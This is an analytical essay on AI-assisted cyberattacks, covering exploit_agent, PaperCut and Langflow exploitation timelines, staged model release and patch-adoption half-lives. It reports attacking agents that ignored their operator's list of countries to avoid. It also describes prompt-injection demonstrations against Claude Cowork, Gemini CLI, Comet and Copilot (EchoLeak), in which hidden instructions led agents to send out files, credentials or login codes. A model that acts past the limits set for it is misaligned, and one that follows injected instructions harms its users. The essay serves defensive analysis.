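The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes exploit_agent, a framework Google's researchers found on a server its operator had left exposed. According to Markovic, the framework compares the code of popular web applications before and after each patch announcement, looks for the flaw, writes an exploit and runs it. No human is involved, so there is no delay while a person gets started. The server also held data stolen from victims, and the operator seems to have been most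 interested in French media, entertainment and education sites. In September, the same group at Google had said that it had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets.

Attackers may not even need a patch to find a flaw. Anil Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, wrote in August 2026 about a security flaw that his own agents could find "just by knowing roughly what it was about", and he could have exploited it well before the public patch. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes the note together with a comment by Simon Willison, who concluded that such speed looks incompatible with embargoes, in which open-source maintainers tell a few trusted people about a flaw and keep it from everyone else until the fix is ready. If a hint is enough, one careless message from any of those people can reveal the flaw.

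Agents make vague hints more valuable to attackers, as an invented example shows. Suppose a program has 200 components and an agent can search each one thoroughly for $25 in model time. CyberInsider reports that researchers at Searchlight Cyber spent about that much on the work that uncovered a serious flaw in WordPress, and that attackers have since exploited the flaw. Searching all 200 components costs 200 × $25 = $5,000 and may turn up nothing. If a hint narrows the search to four components, it costs $100, and the attacker knows there is something to find. If the search instead takes $10,000 of an expert's time per component, checking those four costs $40,000, and most attackers would ignore the hint.

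Madhavapeddy's experience is a single case, and he is an expert who could tell a real flaw from a plausible mistake, which many people can't do. Markovic quotes Google's complaint about "LLM-generated exploits that are claimed to work but don't", which now waste defenders' time. The argument from cost also weakens the case for stricter embargoes. If searching the whole program costs $5,000, a well-funded attacker doesn't need the rumor either, so keeping quiet helps only against attackers who would not otherwise have searched.

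### How long the abilities had been public

Calculating the exact time from release to misuse requires knowing which model the attackers used and when it, or something equally capable, first became public. Both are known in hardly any cases.

Google's May report describes the first known zero-day exploit that criminals built with AI, a script that bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool. A criminal group planned to use it on a large scale, but Google reported the flaw to the vendor and may have stopped the campaign before it began. Google does not name the model the attackers used, but says it does not believe it was Gemini, its own model.

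Google has high confidence that AI helped find this flaw and write the exploit, but its evidence is much stronger for the writing. The script contained textbook formatting, long explanatory comments and an invented severity score, which all suggest that a model wrote it. These features are weak evidence of who found the flaw, so Google relies on the type of flaw instead. It was a mistaken assumption about trust, which ordinary scanning tools miss and language models are good at spotting, though a person could also have found it.

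The PHP attacks of October 2026 are even weaker evidence. According to OffSeq, a site that collects vulnerability reports, emergency patches for two flaws known together as PHP2Shell were released on October 21, shortly after the first exploitation attempts. That makes the flaws zero-days, but OffSeq's account gives no sign that the attackers used AI, and attackers were finding zero-days long before language models existed. The attacks count as early exploitation, but they aren't yet evidence of how quickly criminals adopt a new model.

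In an older case, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to automate most of an espionage campaign. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals first reported ‘AI-orchestrated cyber espionage’ campaign using Claude* (2025) reports that the campaign targeted about 30 organizations and lists exploit development among the tasks the attackers gave Claude. A publicly sold model could therefore do this kind of work, with some human direction, by November 2025 at the latest.

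The table compares each attack with the earliest sign, among the cases here, that something comparable was already public.

| Attack | Model | Earlier sign of a comparable ability | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-day in an administration tool, reported May 11, 2026 | Not identified, probably not Gemini | Claude developing exploits for spies, reported November 13, 2025 | 179 |
| PaperCut campaign, begun August 31, 2026 | DeepSeek, version not given | DeepSeek agent choosing targets and trying exploits, May 7, 2026 | 116 |
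| exploit_agent, reported November 16, 2026 | Several frontier and locally run models | Researchers building PaperCut exploits with models, by August 28, 2026 | 80 |
| PHP flaws, exploited shortly before October 21, 2026 | No evidence of AI use | None | None |

The start and end dates of these intervals are imprecise. Each ability existed before anyone reported it, which makes the true interval longer, but in the first and third rows the attackers had started before anyone caught them, which makes it shorter. The events in each row also match only roughly, since the DeepSeek agent of May failed where the one of August succeeded. Criminals seem to have taken months so far to turn a public ability into working attacks. But the falling numbers in the last column aren't evidence that attackers are getting faster, because each row compares a different pair of events.

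### What holding back a frontier model could have prevented

Withholding the newest American models would not have stopped the PaperCut campaign. Anthropic had restricted one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected defenders since April under Project Glasswing, and the attacker did without it. No company could have stopped the campaign by closing the attacker's account either, because DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models.

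What staging can buy is time until an open-weight model catches up. Let *s* be the number of months for which a company keeps a model from the public after giving it to defenders, and *L* the number of months before attackers can get an open-weight equivalent. Even if the vetting is perfect, the defenders' head start is then at most

min(*s*, *L*).

If *L* is nine months, six months of staging buys six months and eighteen months of staging buys nine.

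The cases allow a crude guess at *L*. The DeepSeek agents attacked PaperCut servers 291 days after Anthropic reported the Claude campaign on November 13, 2025. That interval includes the time the PaperCut attacker spent adapting the model, so DeepSeek's models may have been capable enough much earlier. The lag could also be longer, because the spies were at work before Anthropic reported them, and breaking into chosen organizations may be harder than attacking every print server with the same two flaws. The estimate is too rough to plan a release around, but the cases are consistent with a lag of several months and not with one of several years.

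Restrictions can still hinder attackers. The attacker whom Unit 42 studied had also set up OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding tools, through a proxy that hid where the requests came from. OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards refused requests that broke its rules and that it had disabled an account it linked to the campaign. Unit 42 thinks such controls probably pushed the attacker to settle for DeepSeek, the most permissive choice. The agent then failed at every target because the targets had safe settings, so a better model might have failed as well.

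Some attackers still prefer frontier models. The operator of exploit_agent had connected several of them, and the trade in pooled accounts would not exist if free models worked just as well. A staged release would have hindered these attackers somewhat, provided that the company checked who its customers were. A slower rollout to anyone with a credit card would only have delayed their access.

### More attackers, faster attackers or better attackers

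The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported on November 24, 2026 that attacks by people using AI agents had shown "a marked rise" since September. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports the agency's assessment that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones. The agency judged the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

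Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), published a week earlier, is more dramatic in tone and also promotes Google's own AI defenses. Despite its headline, Google's researchers also found that the intrusions worked the same way as before, and that attackers still relied on stolen passwords and unpatched systems.

The broader counts are harder to reconcile. VulnCheck's count of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication stayed roughly steady through June 2026, but Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (September 30, 2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation. According to Markovic's summary of its figures, disclosures and exploits both nearly doubled between January and August, and exploited zero-days reached 22 in August, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025.

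Both can be right if most of the increase came in July and August, after VulnCheck's data end. The jump from eight to 22 is too big to be ordinary monthly variation, but it is only one month, and the 22 presumably include the two PaperCut flaws. If disclosures and exploits both doubled, the chance that attackers exploit any given flaw stayed about the same, but defenders would still have twice as many dangerous flaws to deal with.

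AI could produce figures like these by bringing in new attackers, speeding up existing ones, or giving them new capabilities. Staged release would help to a different degree in each case.

The evidence that there are more attackers is weaker than the number of victims suggests. One operator accounted for all 395 organizations in the PaperCut campaign, and GreyNoise had been tracking that operator's address since early July for attacks on other products. Google's researchers list financially motivated criminals and suspected Chinese espionage groups among the users of the new frameworks, and many of these were probably attackers already. According to Newsweek, the FBI warned on December 5 that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, but more campaigns don't necessarily mean more attackers. If many beginners do start launching attacks,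 vetting customers should work best against them, since they are the least able to get accounts or run models themselves.

There is much better evidence that attackers have become faster. Getting from an empty workspace to the first victim took only four hours, and when the PaperCut agents gained full control of a network, it took them between 5 and 144 minutes after getting in. Defenders can respond with faster patching and safe default settings. Holding back a frontier model does little to slow these attacks, because DeepSeek is fast enough for them.

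The strongest reason to withhold a model would be that it makes attackers more capable, and so far there is little sign of that. The PaperCut agents took full control at only 12 of the 395 organizations, about 3%. One of their three routes to full control depended on flaws from 2021 that the victims had never patched, and in at least one case an ordinary web firewall blocked them completely. The agents also disobeyed their operator, who had listed 28 countries to avoid, including Russia and China. GreyNoise's table of victims shows 20 compromised servers in eight of those countries. The AI-built zero-day that Google reported in May worked only for someone who already had a valid password, and SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that errors in the attackers' implementation probably interfered with its use.

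However, the known cases probably make attackers look clumsier than they are. Unit 42's attacker and the operator of exploit_agent were discovered because each had left a server open to the internet, and Google recognized the May exploit partly by comments that a careful criminal would have deleted. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat group, suspects there are many more AI-built zero-days than his team can trace. Outsiders can't check that, but the cases described here would not include attackers who avoid such mistakes.

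## How soon new agents are attacked after launch

Attackers have to learn a product before they can break it, so new software might be safest in its first months. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) tested this idea in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, using flaws that became public between January 1999 and January 2008 in 700 releases of 38 popular products, including operating systems, web browsers and server programs. Users report the easiest ordinary bugs first, so discovery is fastest just after release and then slows, but security flaws did not seem to follow this pattern.

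For each release, Clark and colleagues measured the time until the first exploitable flaw was reported, and the time between the first report and the second. They say a release had a honeymoon if the first interval was longer, as it was for 431 of the 700 releases (62%). The median time to the first report was 110 days, and the range was from one day to more than three years.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If people found flaws at a constant rate, the first wait would be longer than the second about half the time by chance. The observed share of longer first waits is above half overall, but it was 50% for 2001 and 49% for 2004. The 700 releases are also not independent. In 77% of cases, the first flaw found in a release also affected an earlier version, so one discovery could end several honeymoons at once.

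Clark and colleagues counted a flaw once it was public and somebody had demonstrated a practical exploit, so the study also doesn't measure attacks. Criminals might have used the flaw months earlier or not at all.

### Do agents get a honeymoon?

Clark and colleagues attribute the honeymoon to unfamiliarity with the code, and their best evidence comes from comparing new code with reused code. They divided the time from release to the first flaw by the time from the first flaw to the second. This ratio was almost twice as high when the first flaw was in new code as when it came from an older version. Some releases also shipped with a flaw that was already public. Including them cuts the median time to the first flaw to 83 days and the median ratio from 1.54 to 1.0, which eliminates the honeymoon.

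If unfamiliarity with a new system is what slows attackers down, agents should get a short honeymoon after launch or none. An attacker has to study the code or network traffic of an unfamiliar server program, but can attempt a prompt injection by writing a sentence, and can write another if it fails. Most agents also run on one of a few models, in the same kind of loop and with the same kinds of tools, so a trick that works on one is worth trying on the next.

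Anthropic released Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, on January 12, 2026. Two days later, the security company PromptArmor showed that instructions hidden in a document could make Cowork upload the user's files to an attacker's account. The researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the same way of getting data out of another Claude product in October 2025, so PromptArmor had very little to learn about Cowork.

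However, knowing how to attack an agent doesn't give anyone a reason to do it. In its first weeks an agent may have few users, and those users may not yet have connected it to anything worth stealing. Familiarity with the attacks could therefore lead to an earlier first demonstration, even if the first crime is still a long way off.

### What "hacked within days" usually means

People who measure launch-to-attack time stop the clock at four different events:

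- a researcher demonstrates an attack
- somebody attacks a decoy
- somebody attacks a real victim
- somebody attacks victims in large numbers

Only the last three are attacks. Most stories about a new agent being hacked within days concern the first, as the table shows for five well-known products.

| Product | Launch | Demonstration | Time from launch | Fix | Criminal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
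| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | November 1, 2023 | January 2025 | About 14 months | May 2025 | None known to Microsoft at disclosure |
| Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent | June 25, 2025 | June 27, 2025 | 2 days | July 25, 2025 | Unknown |
| Comet, Perplexity's browser agent | July 9, 2025 | July 25, 2025 | 16 days | July 27, 2025, incomplete | Unknown |
| ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent | October 21, 2025 | By October 22, 2025 | 1 day or less | Unknown | Unknown |
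| Claude Cowork | January 12, 2026 | January 14, 2026 | 2 days | Unknown | Unknown |

The security company Tracebit demonstrated an attack on Gemini CLI by hiding instructions in a file in a code repository. When a user asked the agent to look at the code, it ran Tracebit's commands and sent out the user's credentials. Brave, which makes a competing browser, demonstrated an attack on Comet using hidden text in a Reddit comment. If a user had asked Comet to summarize the page, it would have posted their email address and a one-time login code in reply.

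Researchers at Aim Labs found a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, called EchoLeak, that could let an attacker steal confidential data without the victim clicking anything. The attacker could send the victim an email containing instructions for Copilot to follow. If the victim later asked a question that led Copilot to retrieve that email, the instructions could make it put confidential data into the address of an image. The software then fetched the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker's server. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers before the public disclosure in June 2025, and said no customers had been affected.

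EchoLeak looks slow partly because its 14 months measure the time to one famous flaw in Copilot rather than to the first. Other researchers had already demonstrated attacks on Copilot in 2024. People remember the cases in the other four rows because the demonstrations came quickly, so a random sample of new agents would probably show longer waits.

Even so, researchers can find a way to attack a prominent new agent within days. The empty right-hand column is a bigger problem for anyone planning a release, because it should show the time from launch to attack and almost no one can fill it in.

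### The Langflow attack, hour by hour

Attacks on Langflow, the open-source tool for building agents, are much easier to date. Its users run it on their own servers, so a security company can put a vulnerable copy online as a decoy and wait for attacks. The attacks exploited ordinary flaws in the server software and involved no prompt injection, so they are evidence about agent infrastructure, not about fooling models.

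Langflow lets owners make a workflow public so that visitors can run it without logging in. It was supposed to run the stored workflow, but a visitor could send a replacement, and Langflow would run any Python code in it. This flaw, CVE-2026-33017, entered GitHub's public database of security advisories at 20:05 UTC on March 17, 2026.

The security company Sysdig set up decoys within hours. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) gives this sequence:

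| Time (UTC) | Hours after the advisory | Event |
|---|---|---|
| March 17, 20:05 | 0 | GitHub's database publishes the advisory |
| March 18, 16:04 | 20.0 | First attempt, from an automated scanner |
| March 18, 16:39 | 20.6 | The same code arrives from a fourth address |
| March 18, 20:55 | 24.8 | An attacker copies the server's stored settings |

The first wave of attackers only checked whether the flaw worked, by running a harmless command and sending the result to an outside server. Later attackers used their own scripts. One listed directories, read the file of user accounts and tried to download another program from a server that was already running. Another took the environment variables, where a Langflow server usually keeps its database passwords and its keys to cloud accounts and AI services.

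Sysdig saw attacks from six IP addresses in 48 hours. The first four sent identical code and were likely used by one operator. The last two shared a server for receiving stolen data, so two people may have carried out all the attacks.

Sysdig's subtitle, that attackers "compromised Langflow AI pipelines in 20 hours", is misleading. The pipelines were Sysdig's decoys, and at hour 20 the attacker had only run a test. Sysdig's timeline includes no victims, though attackers may well have reached real servers that day.

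The advisory itself contained a working exploit, with commands that a reader could copy, as OSV's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026) shows. OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, last changed its copy at 20:16 on March 17, eleven minutes after publication, so the exploit was available almost 20 hours before the attackers' first attempt. Sysdig also reports that no public exploit existed and that attackers built their own from the advisory's description, but that is true only in the sense that nobody had posted one separately on GitHub. The case is therefore poor evidence that attackers can now turn a vague description into an exploit overnight.

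Attackers may have had the advisory before it entered the shared database on March 17. GitHub's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Langflow via Public Flow Build Endpoint* (2026) gives March 16 as the date the Langflow project published it. If that date is right, the first known attempt came between 40 and 64 hours after publication. Any earlier attempt could have gone unseen because the decoys didn't exist yet.

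### Which version fixed it

No fixed version of Langflow existed when the flaw became public. Langflow then released version 1.8.2, with release notes that listed a fix. The US National Vulnerability Database and GitHub's shared database also listed 1.8.2 as the fixed version, but the project's own advisory listed 1.9.0, which wasn't out yet.

Engelberg and Ouzan (2026), in *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, tested the public exploit on version 1.8.2 and found that it worked with both standard installation methods. The maintainers confirmed that 1.9.0 was the fixed version and corrected the shared database. The CVE record reproduced by OSV (2026) also names 1.9.0.

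Langflow 1.9.0 came out on April 14, according to CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026), a report on another Langflow flaw. Users of the ordinary releases therefore had no real fix for 27 days after the first known attempt, and those who had upgraded to 1.8.2 probably thought they were safe. On May 17, more than a month after the fix, GitLab's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), the software company's database page for the flaw, still listed no available solution.

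### Twenty hours or two years

The 20 hours are a time-to-exploit, measured from disclosure. Langflow had been available since 2023, and its first flaw known to be exploited was CVE-2025-3248. Intruder's vulnerability tracker gives April 7, 2025 as the flaw's publication date, and VulnCheck added it to its catalog five days later. The first known attack therefore came about two years after the product's launch.

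Langflow's attackers responded to disclosures, and they became much more active once the product was popular. A company about to release an agent could misread either figure for how quickly they arrived, concluding from 20 hours that the launch must be perfect or from two years that there is plenty of time to fix things.

The attack on the March flaw is dated to the minute, but how long the vulnerable feature had been available by then is unknown. OSV does not list the version in which the flaw first appeared, and marks every release up to 1.8.1 as affected.

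*Same Target, Different Playbooks* (Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity) lists the dates on which VulnCheck added twelve Langflow flaws to its catalog. VulnCheck added the first in April 2025 and the second 286 days later. The other ten followed at a median interval of about 18 days. This looks a lot like the end of a honeymoon period, in which the first flaw takes a long time to appear and later ones come quickly once attackers know the product.

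But VulnCheck noticed interest in Langflow early in 2026 and set up decoys for it. A company that watches a product more closely will see more attacks on it. The choice of catalog matters too. VulnCheck listed CVE-2026-0770 in February 2026, 157 days before the US government did, and half of the twelve were missing from the government's catalog.

### A flaw that attackers ignored for 232 days

Attackers don't exploit every Langflow flaw quickly. CVE-2026-0768 also let a stranger run Python code on the server without logging in. According to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*, researchers at the security company Trend Micro reported it in July 2025. GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, lists the public disclosure as January 9, 2026 and the first known exploitation as August 29, 232 days later.

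*Hackers Target Langflow in CVE-2026-0768 Attacks* (Paganini, 2026) cites a LinkedIn post by Caitlin Condon, a vice president at VulnCheck, who wrote that the company's decoys had recorded more than 50 attempts in one morning. Within days there were over 360. The attackers wanted the same things as in March, mainly keys for cloud and AI services. All the decoys they hit were in the UK.

Sysdig says the March attack came quickly because the flaw needed no login and was simple to exploit, and because many Langflow servers were exposed and held valuable keys. Most of this was equally true of the January flaw, so it can't explain the difference in speed. Two weeks after the January flaw was disclosed, US government assessors had recorded that attackers could automate its exploitation and that it would give them total control.

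Comparing four of the flaws helps a little:

| Flaw | Public since | Affected versions | Exploit public at disclosure | First known attack | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | April 7, 2025 | Before 1.3.0 | Unknown | By April 12, 2025 | 5 or fewer |
| CVE-2026-33017 | March 17, 2026 | Every release at the time | Yes | March 18, 2026 | 1 |
| CVE-2026-33497 | March 20, 2026 | Before 1.7.1 | Yes | By August 11, 2026 | 144 or fewer |
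| CVE-2026-0768 | January 9, 2026 | Up to 1.4.2 | No | August 29, 2026 | 232 |

CVE-2026-33497 is evidence against the obvious explanation for the difference between the March and January flaws, which is that only the March flaw came with a ready-made exploit. VulnCheck knew of no public exploit for the January flaw even when the attacks began. But the advisory for CVE-2026-33497 contained a one-line exploit that could steal the key Langflow uses to sign logins, and CrowdSec still saw little interest for months. A ready-made test for a popular scanning tool appeared on July 13, and CrowdSec saw its first matching request on August 19. However, CrowdSec only began looking for such requests on August 3, and VulnCheck had already listed the flaw on August 11.

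The number of vulnerable servers better fits the differences in how soon attacks began. In March, every release was vulnerable and no fix was available. When the two flaws that attackers were slower to exploit became public, recent versions were already safe from them, so a scan would have found fewer targets. Four flaws that also differ in other ways can't prove this, but it is what one would expect if attackers scan the whole internet and attack any vulnerable server they find.

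Attackers may also simply have got around to Langflow's older flaws in August. VulnCheck listed four of them that month, one with a 2024 CVE number, before it listed the January flaw. CSA Singapore's *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS* (2026), a government alert of August 6, concerns another of the four. Clark and colleagues suggest a similar process as one possible cause of the honeymoon effect, in which other attackers take the first flaw as a sign that the product is weak and look for more.

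For someone putting a Langflow server online, the most useful figure may be the time from launch to break-in. Reiter and colleagues describe a decoy that VulnCheck set up on May 12, 2026, with an old version of Langflow and automatic login. An attacker broke in within eight days using CVE-2026-5027, which VulnCheck didn't add to its own catalog until June 8, 19 days after the break-in. Another attacker used the flaw from April 2025 to break into a second decoy and mine cryptocurrency on it.

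### Why there are so few known victims

VulnCheck has recorded more than 15,000 successful attacks on Langflow, all against its own decoys. CrowdSec counted 275 addresses trying to exploit CVE-2026-33497 in August, but it can't confirm that any succeeded and warns that one operator may have used many of the addresses. The Stack's *Langflow instances are getting exploited again* reports that attackers have used two other flaws to breach Langflow servers. Hundreds of vulnerable servers are still online, so real victims are very likely, but the date of the first one is unknown.

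There is even less evidence about prompt injection, possibly because attackers rarely try it, victims don't notice it, or it isn't profitable.

Poor detection could hide many attacks. Someone who breaks into a server leaves traces in its logs, but a hijacked agent uses its owner's account and permissions, so an email it sends to a thief looks like any other email it sends. The company that runs the agent often owns the logs that could show why it sent the email. If each victim had a 1% chance of noticing the attack and making it public, there would be about a 5% chance (0.99^300) that the public heard of none of 300 victims. At that rate, the absence of known victims is compatible with a couple of hundred real ones, but hardly with many thousands.

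Decoys are less useful for studying attacks that hide instructions on web pages. Attackers will find a fake Langflow server by scanning, but someone who hides instructions on a page waits for agents to visit it, so researchers have to find the page themselves. Even then, they don't learn whether any agent followed the instructions, which could be a joke, like the request for a flan recipe.

Low payoff seems to me the most underrated of the three, because it can change quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hidden instruction fools 2% of the agents that read it, and one in ten of those agents can reach something worth $50 to the attacker. Each reading is then worth 0.02 × 0.1 × $50 = $0.10. The attacker earns $50 if 500 agents read the page, which nobody would bother with, but $50,000 if 500,000 equally vulnerable agents read it.

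Langflow's attackers did not have this problem, because one server could hold keys that they could use the same day. By contrast, an agent that is new or open to only a few people has few users worth stealing from, so its first weeks are likely to be quiet whether or not it is secure. A developer who widens access because nothing has happened yet may be mistaking a lack of worthwhile targets for security.

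## How quickly fixes reach users

When attackers target an agent, its users stay exposed until somebody writes a fix and the fix reaches them. *The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) measured these two delays separately. The patching delay runs from the disclosure of a flaw to the release of a patch, and depends on the vendor. The deployment delay runs from that release until the vulnerable systems have the patch, and usually depends on the users.

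A patch adoption curve shows only the deployment delay. Researchers often plot it as the share of systems still unpatched, and the half-life is the time that share takes to halve. If 1,000 servers need a fix and the half-life is 10 days, 500 are unpatched after 10 days, 250 after 20 and 125 after 30. At that pace, about one would be left after 100 days. Real curves tend to start like this and then flatten, because some systems stay unpatched for months or years.

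### Fast vendors, slow users

Nappa and colleagues used records from Symantec's security software on 8.4 million Windows computers to follow 1,593 flaws disclosed between 2008 and 2012 in ten desktop programs. Vendors were quick, with patching beginning within a week of disclosure, before or after, for 77% of the flaws and within 30 days for 92%. Users took much longer, as these medians for six of the programs show.

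| Program | Days until half of vulnerable computers had the fix | Days until 90% had it | Share of updates that reached 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 15 | 246 | 93% |
| Firefox | 36 | 179 | 39% |
| Word | 79 | 799 | 50% |
| Adobe Reader | 188 | 219 | 13% |
| Flash Player | 247 | 689 | 5% |
| Wireshark | Not reached | Not reached | 0% |

The times to reach 90% cover only the updates that reached it during the study. Most Firefox updates did not, although Firefox seems faster than Chrome on this measure.

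Chrome's 246 days are surprising, because Chrome updates itself silently. An earlier study, based on visits to Google's servers, had found 97% of active copies up to date within 21 days. Nappa and colleagues also counted copies that people had installed but rarely opened, which an attacker can still sometimes reach. In one attack they describe, the user's Flash plug-in is up to date, but a malicious video opens in another program that has its own old copy of Flash.

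One study found that, for 54 flaws with a known exploit date, the median share of computers already patched when the exploit appeared was at most 14%. The true figure is probably lower, since some exploits existed before anyone recorded them.

Flash is gone and browsers now update themselves more reliably, so these medians are a poor guide to desktop computers in 2026. Servers, which are closer to the machines that run self-hosted agents, have also often gone unpatched. *Navigating Software Vulnerabilities* (Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein, 2024) tracked the Apache web server at more than 150,000 medium and large US organizations from 2000 to 2018, using version numbers preserved in the Internet Archive. In an average month, 57% of the organizations were running a version with a severe flaw even though a safe version was available.

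NBER's *Software Vulnerability Management* (2024), a summary of the same research, puts the share with any known severe flaw at 68%. Failure to install an available fix therefore accounts for 57 of those 68 percentage points, or about 84%. The version numbers may overstate the problem somewhat, because some Linux distributors patch an old version without changing its number.

Organizations whose websites ran on a large cloud service were 11% to 20% less likely to have a severe flaw they could have fixed. This correlation may exist because careful organizations prefer the cloud. Vendors can make more use of the finding that organizations updated faster when a release fixed more severe flaws, and more slowly when it also contained new features or minor fixes. Most of the variation remained unexplained.

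### What Verizon's 43 days measure

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that the median time to fully resolve a flaw in CISA's catalog of exploited flaws was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. Organizations fully resolved only 26% of these flaws, down from 38%, and the median organization had 50% more of them to patch. The data run from November 2024 to October 2025 and, according to CyberScoop, cover more than 13,000 organizations.

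The 43-day median measures how long organizations took to resolve a flaw fully, so it isn't a half-life. An organization that patches 99 of its 100 machines in the first week and the last one on day 43 counts as taking 43 days. And since organizations fully resolved only 26% of the flaws, the median probably leaves out the rest.

Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) comes closer to measuring a half-life. Qualys, a security company that supplied Verizon with data, counts each flaw on each machine separately and includes unrepaired ones. The table shows its figures for the same twelve months. The last column is calculated from the other two.

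| Days since CISA listed the flaw | Still open | Half-life since the row above (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.8% | |
| 7 | 68.1% | 21 |
| 28 | 35.0% | 22 |
| 91 | 20.6% | 82 |
| 182 | 13.4% | 147 |
| 364 | 9.0% | 317 |

Half of the cases were closed by about day 17, but progress then slowed, and 9% were still open after a year. The count starts when CISA lists a flaw, which may be well after the patch, so these figures give a reasonable idea of the shape of the patch adoption curve but don't measure it exactly.

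The previous year's curve was better at every point, with 27.0% still open after 28 days and 5.1% after a year. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, argues that defenders did not slow down, because the median time from detection to repair was nine days in both years while the number of cases grew by 78%. But that median counts only repaired cases, so it would also have stayed at nine days if organizations had kept fixing the easy machines and neglected the rest. The article concludes that only automation can close the gap, and Abbasi works for Qualys, which sells tools for automating this work.

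In a passage quoted by the security company runZero (2026), Verizon says that organizations at their best fix 30% to 40% of cases in the first week after detection, and suggests this might be a "speed of light" for repairs. That seems too strong, because Nappa and colleagues cite a study of 300 million Windows Update users in which 80% received a patch within 24 hours. If there is a limit of 40% in the first week, it comes from how companies test, approve and schedule fixes, which they could change.

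### Adding up the exposure

How much harm slow patching does also depends on when attacks begin. Suppose the unpatched share halves every *H* days, so that on day *s* after the patch it is 2^(−*s*/*H*). If attacks begin on day *t*, the exposure per system is the area under the curve from day *t* onwards:

exposure = (*H* / ln 2) × 2^(−*t*/*H*) system-days.

The factor 2^(−*t*/*H*) is the share of systems still unpatched when the attacks begin, and *H* / ln 2, or about 1.44 × *H*, is how much longer those systems will stay unpatched on average.

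For *t*, one can use Mandiant's average time-to-exploit, 63 days for 2018–19 and 5 days for 2023. For *H*, one can use seven days for fast patching and Verizon's 43 days for slow patching, although the 43 days aren't a true half-life.

| Half-life *H* | Attacks begin on day *t* | Unpatched at that point | Exposure per system (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 63 | 36% | 22 |
| 43 | 5 | 92% | 57 |
| 7 | 5 | 61% | 6 |

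With slow patching, earlier attacks raise the exposure from 22 days to 57. Faster patching cuts it to 6 days, below the original 22, even with the earlier attacks.

If attacks begin before a patch is released, every system is exposed until the release, and the full exposure from the installation curve is added to that. For a flaw attacked seven days before its patch, the exposure is 7 + 62 = 69 days with the slow half-life and 7 + 10 = 17 days with the fast one. So even against a zero-day, quick installation removes about three-quarters of the exposure.

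The formula assumes exponential decay with a constant half-life, which understates how many cases stay open for a long time. In Qualys's data, the half-life was about 22 days in the first month. At that rate, about one case in 100,000 would have been open after a year, but one in eleven still was. Exposure between day 5 and day 364 would have been about 23 days per system, while the area under Qualys's actual points is about 64 days. The table's 57 days is close to this only because the formula uses a half-life that is too long for most machines, which offsets its undercount of the cases that stay open longest.

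Patching can also speed up again after it slows, which a fixed half-life doesn't allow for. Nappa and colleagues describe a study of a 2002 flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, with a fitted half-life of 6.3 days. But the patching came in two waves, one after the disclosure and another after a worm began to exploit the flaw. Many administrators evidently waited for an attack before patching.

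The half-life also varies by kind of system. Cyentia's *Patching, Fast and Slow* gives a half-life of 36 days for flaws in Microsoft systems and 369 days for those in network appliances. Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life* reports 159 days across more than 500 firms, but it uses older data on flaws of every kind, most of which nobody was exploiting. A company that wants to know how long its own users will be exposed has to look at how its product gets updated rather than rely on an average from these studies.

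### Three ways to update an agent

| Update path | Who must act once a fix exists | What usually causes the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted agent | The vendor | Writing and testing the fix |
| Self-hosted framework | Every operator | Operators who don't notice, or fear breaking something |
| Third-party connector | The connector's maintainer, then often its users | The slowest maintainer in the chain |

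A hosted agent runs on the vendor's servers, so the vendor can update it for all users at once and the deployment delay is close to zero. The patching delay can still be long. Microsoft, for example, took about four months to fix EchoLeak. Customers didn't have to install anything, but they had no way to get the fix sooner.

Many agents from large companies run only partly on the company's servers. Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, sends its requests to a model on Google's servers, but the program that runs the commands is on the user's computer. When Google fixed the flaw that Tracebit had found, users still needed the new version to get the fix.

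When a framework is self-hosted, every operator has to install fixes themselves. One example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent formerly known as Clawdbot and Moltbot. On January 29, 2026, its developers released a version that fixed three serious flaws, including one that let an attacker take full control of the agent if its user clicked on a crafted link.

The security company SecurityScorecard then scanned the internet for OpenClaw control panels that anyone could reach. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that it found 40,214 instances at 28,663 addresses. According to HEAL Security, 78% of the exposed instances were still running versions from before the fix.

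SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the scan on February 9. If the 78% dates from about then, eleven days after the release, it implies a half-life of about a month. This is a guess from one data point, and it is probably too optimistic because OpenClaw was growing fast, and everyone who first installed it in those eleven days would have counted as up to date without having patched anything.

The scan's other figures are harder to use. SiliconANGLE reports that 12,812 instances were open to remote code execution and that 63% of deployments were exploitable. But 12,812 is 32% of the instances, or 45% of the addresses, so the two figures must be based on different definitions. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) describes a separate scan that had found more than 17,500 instances vulnerable to the crafted-link flaw by February 3.

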